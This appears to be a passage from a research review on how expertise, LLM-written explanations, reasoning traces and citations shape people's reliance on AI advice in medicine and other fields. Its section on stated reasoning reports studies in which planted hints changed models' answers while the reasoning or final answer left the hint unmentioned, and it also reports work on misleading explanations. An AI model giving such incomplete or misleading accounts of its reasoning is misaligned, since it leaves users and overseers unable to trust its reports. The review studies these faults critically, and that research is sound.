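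Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time at the start, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70% and could lose far more. Their task also had only two possible answers, so every switch to a wrong answer from the model lowered their accuracy. Most physicians started with a wrong diagnosis, and replacing it with the model's wrong diagnosis left their accuracy unchanged, so a physician could have accepted every one of the model's mistakes and shown almost no decline.

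The physicians certainly used the model's suggestions. The share of cases in which their three diagnoses included the right one rose from 16.1% to about 60%. Wrong suggestions probably made it onto their lists at least some of the time too, though a physician who can list three diagnoses can include the model's without fully believing it. A count of how often physicians adopted the model's wrong diagnoses would be much better evidence of resistance than their accuracy.

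### Medical students and years of practice

Because the two tasks weren't comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that expertise protects people, since both groups faced the same kind of cases.

The researchers counted participants as "deferential" if they were correct only on cases that the model also got right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (p = 0.005).

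This measure doesn't distinguish following the model from being bad at the task. Suppose a physician ignores the model completely and gets 11.5% of cases right. That physician has a 70% to 80% chance of missing all of the two or three cases that the model gets wrong, and would then count as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would be more likely to be labelled deferential even if they were no more trusting. Deferential lay people had also been less accurate before they saw the AI (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others), but for the same reason, some difference would appear even if nobody had followed the model.

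Columbia DBMI's account describes resilience as increasing directly with clinical experience, based on the comparison between students and physicians. But the preprint's breakdown by years of practice shows no steady trend. Among students and physicians combined, those with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential 16 points less often than those with one to three years. For those with more than 20 years, the difference was only 3 points, with a confidence interval from 27 points lower to 21 points higher. Among physicians alone, no experience group differed significantly from those with one to three years.

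A short reasoning test, made up of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, predicted deference more clearly. One puzzle is how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers print 10 pages in 10 seconds. Physicians with higher scores were less likely to be deferential (p = 0.004), even after adjustment for experience and knowledge of skin disease. Some of the protection may therefore come from a habit of checking one's first thought, which medical training doesn't guarantee.

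The physicians' resistance may also depend on when they see the explanation. Among those who got GPT-4V's text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. This is sensible advice, but the groups were small, and the difference in deference was not significant once the analysis adjusted for other factors. The order also made no difference to final accuracy in either population.

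### Experts reject good advice too

Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, combined an online experiment with a survey and found that expertise in the task's domain lowered trust in a system that gave advice. They conclude that explanations may be overrated for people with little expertise but are vital for experts. A fall in average trust can't show whether experts were better at picking out the bad advice, because experts who trust all AI advice less will accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

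*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with non-tutors recruited online on decisions about tutoring. The non-tutors followed the AI more often and accepted more of its mistakes, but they were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. Written reasons made users more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, much as GPT-4V's text did for lay people in the skin cancer task.

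According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experienced radiologists more often ignore correct advice, especially if it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are easier to mislead. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), skilled quiz players more often relied too little on AI than too much. They missed useful AI help in 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them in 1.7%.

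Experts can also hold an early mistake against a system for too long. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) used an image classifier that explained its answers. Its overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but its errors came either early or late in the session. Experts who saw errors first recognized them, formed a bad impression, and trusted the classifier too little for the rest of the session. Experts who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust as they watched it perform, while novices tended to rely on it too much.

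Explanations may help experts most when they show that an AI's logic differs from the experts' own. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions with real payoffs and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, delegated more predictions, and chose better which ones to delegate. These benefits appeared mainly when the explanation revealed such a difference.

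This counts against the view that professionals need to recognise their own reasoning in an explanation, because when the system's logic differs from their own, experts have a reason to ask which is better at a particular kind of case. But these experts were deciding when to delegate, and a doctor judging a single diagnosis might be put off by an unfamiliar reason.

### Three things called expertise

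Studies use the word "expertise" for at least three things, which can come apart:

- **Skill at the task** is how often someone gets the right answer without help.
- **Knowledge of the concepts** is knowing what the field considers relevant, such as that an irregular border is a sign of melanoma.
- **Familiarity with AI** is knowing how such systems work and fail.

Someone can learn the signs of melanoma in ten minutes and still be poor at judging whether a mole's border is irregular. An excellent radiologist may not know that heat maps can mislead, though an engineer who has never seen a chest X-ray might.

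Most of these studies compare groups that differ in both skill and knowledge. Physicians know more about skin disease than students and have also seen more patients, so the results can't show which protected them. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) isolated the effect of knowledge better by providing it to only some of the non-experts.

Familiarity with AI also seems to give users some protection from misleading explanations. In *When AI Persuades*, average trust in such explanations was 4.72 among people with little or no familiarity with AI and 4.21 among AI experts. The experts trusted sound explanations less too, so part of the difference is general caution.

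People with little skill may overrate themselves and refuse advice they need, so *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* measured the actual skill of 529 people separately from how familiar they said they were with the task. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of used-car pricing, asked users to rate their familiarity with car prices and with AI separately, but neither self-rating is a direct measure of skill.

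| Study | What differed between users | Sense of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Medical students and physicians | Skill and knowledge together |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Non-tutors and experienced tutors | Skill and knowledge together |
| Bayer and colleagues | Expertise in the task's domain | Skill and knowledge, not separated |
| Dikmen and Burns | Access to domain knowledge | Knowledge of the concepts |
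| *When AI Persuades* | Familiarity with AI | Familiarity with AI |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Self-rated familiarity with car prices and with AI | Belief about one's expertise, asked separately for the task and AI |
| *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* | Measured skill and self-reported familiarity | Skill, and belief about one's expertise |

### Giving the knowledge to the user

Dikmen and Burns had non-experts invest money in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend directly to each other. An AI assistant advised them, and some participants also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified. Those participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and said they trusted it less. Designers of grounded explanations usually hope to increase trust, but the decrease here may have been healthy.

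The effect on investing performance is less clear. Dikmen and Burns report no overall change, but Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reports better task performance in what appears to be the same experiment. The two may define performance differently. If overall performance did stay the same, then either the assistant's mistakes did little harm or participants lost the benefit elsewhere, perhaps by rejecting some good advice.

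According to the thesis, 60 people took part, and the domain knowledge appeared on a separate display, inside the AI assistant, or not at all. This is almost exactly the comparison needed to test whether users should get the knowledge directly or through the system's explanation. But the main findings combine the two groups that had domain knowledge, so they support providing it without showing where it should go. With about 20 people in each condition, the study could have detected only a very large difference between the two displays.

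An earlier study in the thesis added domain knowledge to explanations of credit decisions and asked 100 people online what they thought of the AI. Their opinions of the AI improved somewhat, which is a different benefit from noticing its mistakes.

The skin cancer experiment suggests that a short lesson offers limited protection against a convincing wrong explanation. Before seeing any test photographs, all the lay participants learned the ABCDE rule for melanoma (the ABCD signs plus change over time) and answered practice questions with feedback. Xu and colleagues instructed GPT-4V to follow the same rule in its explanations. The participants therefore knew the concepts in the explanations, but these still misled them more than any other kind of support did.

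The lesson may have reduced the harm, but there was no comparison group without it. It taught people the concepts but gave them little skill in applying them. Border irregularity, for example, is a matter of degree, and a beginner who reads that a border is irregular may start to see it that way. A lesson can even create a new weakness, as it may have for the students in Han and colleagues' experiment, whose expertise in butterflies came from a brief introduction.

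Domain knowledge probably protects users best when they can apply it without the system's help. An investor can compare a borrower's debts with their income and get a definite answer, but a beginner looking at a mole has to make a judgment that takes practice. If users can't make that judgment themselves, an explanation that uses domain concepts makes it for them, and they are no better able to notice an error.

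Experts may mostly need a reason to use their expertise. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which professional loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. Giving experts a way to challenge the system may not be enough, since the 12 dermatology experts who could edit a model's concepts showed no clear gain in accuracy from doing so.

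The present evidence somewhat favors giving users knowledge they can apply themselves over adding it to explanations, at least for catching wrong answers. That evidence comes largely from one small experiment on lending, and it does not extend to errors about the model.

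## Whether explanations written by language models earn the trust they receive

The melanoma system can name only the signs on its list, and a decision tree can use only the features in its data, but a language model can write an explanation in the terms of any field, whether the answer is right or wrong. Designers therefore no longer need an ontology or a panel of dermatologists to produce an explanation that looks aligned with domain knowledge. If wrong answers come with the same professional vocabulary as right ones, it does little to help users tell them apart.

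A language model's explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer. Many current models, called reasoning models, write out their working in a long reasoning trace before answering. Because the trace comes first, it can affect the answer, which a post-hoc explanation can't do. But the trace can still leave out what actually determined the answer.

### What the stated reasoning leaves out

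Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If a model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint evidently affected the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested several kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models. On average, the hints changed 20.2% to 44.6% of answers, depending on the model.

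*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had swayed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither did. Someone who read only the final answer would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases.

The true figure could be worse, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a text can mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided the answer. Planted hints are artificial, but a referral letter that names the suspected disease might influence a medical model in much the same way.

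Reading the trace would have revealed the hint more often, since 87.9% of the traces mentioned it. But most people can't read the full trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead.

### Judging answers that users can't check

Palod and colleagues tested whether traces, summaries and other explanations help people notice wrong answers. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of which were right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

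The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with arguments in its favour, which a different model wrote afterwards
- the answer with arguments for and against it, which that other model also wrote

They define false trust as the share of the answers a person judged correct that were in fact wrong.

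| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Users' accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The figures in Palod and colleagues' study don't support their conclusions that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest with no explanation. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so people told the two apart as well with the trace as with arguments on both sides. One-sided arguments come closest to the paper's description,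 since they were the only explanations that made people accept more wrong answers, but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

All of these differences are uncertain because each condition included only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The 7-point advantage of two-sided arguments over the bare answer could easily be due to chance.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The next table gives their accuracy, followed by their false trust.

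| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Arguments for | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

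People who knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with arguments on both sides. Perhaps the counterarguments led them to abandon correct judgments. But this column may rest on very few responses (8 out of 13 would give 61.5%), so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from it.

The last column matters most for lay people who consult a model about medicine or law. When people couldn't solve a problem, one-sided arguments barely changed false trust compared with no explanation. The trace did slightly better than arguments for both sides. One-sided arguments are probably also the most common kind of explanation, because a model writes them when asked to justify an answer.

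Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. The arguments came from a model that had no part in producing the answer, whereas the trace was the text that led up to it. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although only half of the answers were right. They judged answers correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for people who found the trace unhelpful.

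The advantage of presenting arguments on both sides also depends on how often the model is right. If acceptance rates stayed the same, one-sided arguments would make people more accurate overall than two-sided ones once the model was right more than about 64% of the time. People would still accept a larger share of the model's mistakes, but the model would make fewer of them.

### Misleading and honest explanations

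*When AI Persuades*, published in February 2026, measured trust in explanations written to support wrong answers. Each of 205 people rated 40 explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty were misleading and ten were honest explanations of right answers.

The paper's best-known result is that trust was almost the same for misleading explanations (4.53) and honest ones (4.59). This comparison covers only the roughly 65% of cases in which people said they had based their rating on the explanation. Across all cases, honest explanations scored 0.37 points higher. When people relied on what they already knew, the gap was much wider, with 4.47 for misleading explanations and 5.76 for honest ones.

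The field made a large difference.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | Misleading | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine and business, people trusted the misleading explanations more than the honest ones. The researchers suggest that readers can find flaws in an argument about logic or law, but struggle to doubt a factual-sounding explanation when they don't know the facts. The misleading explanations also scored 0.20 points higher than the honest ones on hard questions, though they scored lower on easy questions (3.69 versus 4.98).

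People with a bachelor's degree trusted misleading explanations 0.56 points less than honest ones, and those with a master's trusted them 0.59 points less. The gap was only 0.19 points among people with less education. Among people aged 18 to 24 it was 0.14 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and among those aged 65 and over it was 1.07 points, though that group was small.

People who trusted AI strongly before the study rated misleading explanations 4.61 and honest ones 5.78. The researchers also call this group especially vulnerable, because 4.61 is fairly high. But the gap of 1.17 points means the group did better than most by the stricter definition of calibration.

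The study can't show how much of the trust in wrong answers came from the explanations, because nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation. People may have trusted some of the wrong medical answers simply because they seemed plausible. The researchers also treated the ratings as independent, although each person gave 40 of them, so the differences between fields and groups are less certain than the p-values suggest. The study measured only stated trust, not reliance.

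### What radiologists did with written reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on professionals, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, and recorded diagnoses instead of ratings. They gave the same 20 cases with scans to 101 US radiologists, 20 of whom specialised in neuroradiology. A control group worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

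| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy (first diagnosis) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
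| Followed a wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step group was significantly more accurate than the control group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. This is true compared with the list of five, but radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the step-by-step text as with the short answer.

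Something else must then account for most of the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer. GPT-4 was 5 points more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so this group received better advice. The step-by-step text still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong. They point out that this excludes the cases where the AI's support made the most difference.

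The radiologists who read step-by-step explanations followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation contained errors than when it didn't. If they had used the reasoning to judge the advice, one would expect the opposite. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* found flawed reasoning in 35.5% of the cases that GPT-4V answered correctly, on image quizzes from the same medical journal that supplied the radiologists' cases.

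The list of five did poorly even though it is the closest format to how doctors normally work. Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis and use it to avoid settling on one idea too early. In the experiment it seems to have had the opposite effect, perhaps because five named possibilities look like a complete set. But GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases in this format, and some of those wrong diagnoses may have been especially plausible.

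A better rationale can make people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from ChatGPT models. Higher-quality rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, that would raise the figure to about 42%.

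In one case, a model suggested the wrong tumour with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted it. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). But the study did not randomize the rationales. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to defend well, and readers might have accepted it whatever the rationale.

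Little evidence about rationales comes from neuroradiology. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*, Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4V answer questions about 29 cases, give a rationale for each answer and state what percentage of it came from the image and from the text. GPT-4V was right 76% of the time. The model generated these percentages itself, and they are not a validated measure of what it used. No doctors took part as users.

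*The Expertise Paradox* tested people, including four neuroradiologists, on 40 brain scans, but it studied suggested diagnoses rather than rationales. The readers described each scan, and the models worked from those descriptions. *LLM support in brain MRI shows an expertise paradox* reports that experienced readers wrote better descriptions and so got better suggestions, but gained less from them. Readers changed wrong diagnoses to right ones more often than the reverse.

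Physicians seem to value seeing a model's working. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), they ranked models by how willing they would be to rely on them, and the rankings correlated (0.608) with their approval of the visible process. According to one comment, the process proved that the model was "genuinely interpreting the visual data". Text about an image is weak proof of that, since a model can describe a finding without having used it. The rankings record only what physicians said they would do, although the paper calls this behavioural trust.

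### Whether a checkable source changes reliance

A link to a source should be the safest kind of explanation, but only if users open it, because they can then check the source without knowing anything about the model. For example, they can see whether a cited guideline recommends the treatment, however convincing the answer sounds.

Users check few of the references that AI systems give them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) recorded how people used references in several of these systems. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were still mostly above 4, including for systems whose references were less accurate.

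Citations can raise trust even when readers don't open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) reports a study in which people asked a language model their own questions and got answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Both kinds raised the trust people reported. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but it isn't clear why. They may have been suspicious from the start, or clicked on a random citation and found it irrelevant to their question.

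Sources that look relevant can also fail to support the answer. Physicians found that about four in ten of the references from the dermatology assistant by Chanda, Wies and colleagues had this problem. A doctor who reads only a guideline's name can't tell which references support the answer.

The evidence that sources improve users' behaviour comes mainly from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a large preregistered experiment on explanations, clickable sources and inconsistencies. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The experiment used general-knowledge questions, which a single sentence on a web page can often answer. When the source is a guideline cited for a diagnosis, the reader usually still has to decide whether it fits the patient.

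*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) studied whether information about sources makes people prefer better answers. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question, one better than the other, and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same two answers with explanations and chose again. Some explanations listed supporting passages, some linked each statement to a passage, and the rest noted which aspects of the topic an answer left out.

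Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 cases without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases they switched from the worse answer to the better one, most often (27 times) when the explanation linked individual statements to passages. Even with explanations, they did not choose the better answer in 45% of cases. Their comments suggest they often trusted an answer because it was clear or gave practical advice. On subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best, they tended to dismiss sources altogether.

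This test favours sources. Every explanation was truthful, and some of the worse answers carried a notice that they had "no traceable origin", so a worker could pick the other answer without opening any passages. Those answers counted as worse because the model had written them from memory, which doesn't make them false. Only 21 workers took part, and the six who completed all five sets of questions supplied 60% of the judgments. No control group judged the answers twice without explanations.

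Sources can therefore change what people rely on, but seemingly more because they are present than because people check them. This helps users when a system shows sources only for answers that deserve them. When a system attaches a citation to every answer, users still trust the answers more, but the presence of a citation no longer helps them tell which ones deserve it.

Few user studies have tested language-model explanations that are linked to knowledge graphs. In recommender systems, explanations with such links raised users' trust even when the system hadn't used the links to choose the item, and there is no obvious reason to expect a different effect with language models.

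### Remedies tested on people and remedies only proposed

Giving arguments for and against an answer is the most promising change to the text itself. These arguments are easy to add, and in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. But a model can argue for or against any answer, so a reader who can't judge the arguments may just become less sure of every answer. Acceptance of right answers did not fall in the experiment, which is encouraging, but only about 25 people saw this format. Nobody seems to have tested it on doctors with real cases.

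Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Bo and colleagues tested several ways of reducing overreliance on language models. The methods reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. Any test of presenting arguments on both sides should therefore report how often people reject correct answers.

Changing how sources appear may be easier than persuading people to click on them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes research where people engaged more with evidence when it was built into the answer, for instance behind a button that opens it in place. It adds that the best design is still unclear and that most studies use general-knowledge or fact-checking questions, not the personal questions people bring to chatbots.

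Other remedies are still proposals. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) suggests that clinicians could review the evidence its system retrieves and use it in their own reasoning. The paper tested the accuracy of 25 models with this method but not whether clinicians would review the evidence, and the low click rates in other studies are a reason to doubt that they would.

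Afroogh and colleagues propose basing trust on certification by qualified experts instead of on post-hoc explanations. The experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Certification would protect users better than explanations do from a system that writes well but is generally unreliable. It would not help users judge a single answer, because a certificate that a model is right 95% of the time doesn't show which answers are wrong.
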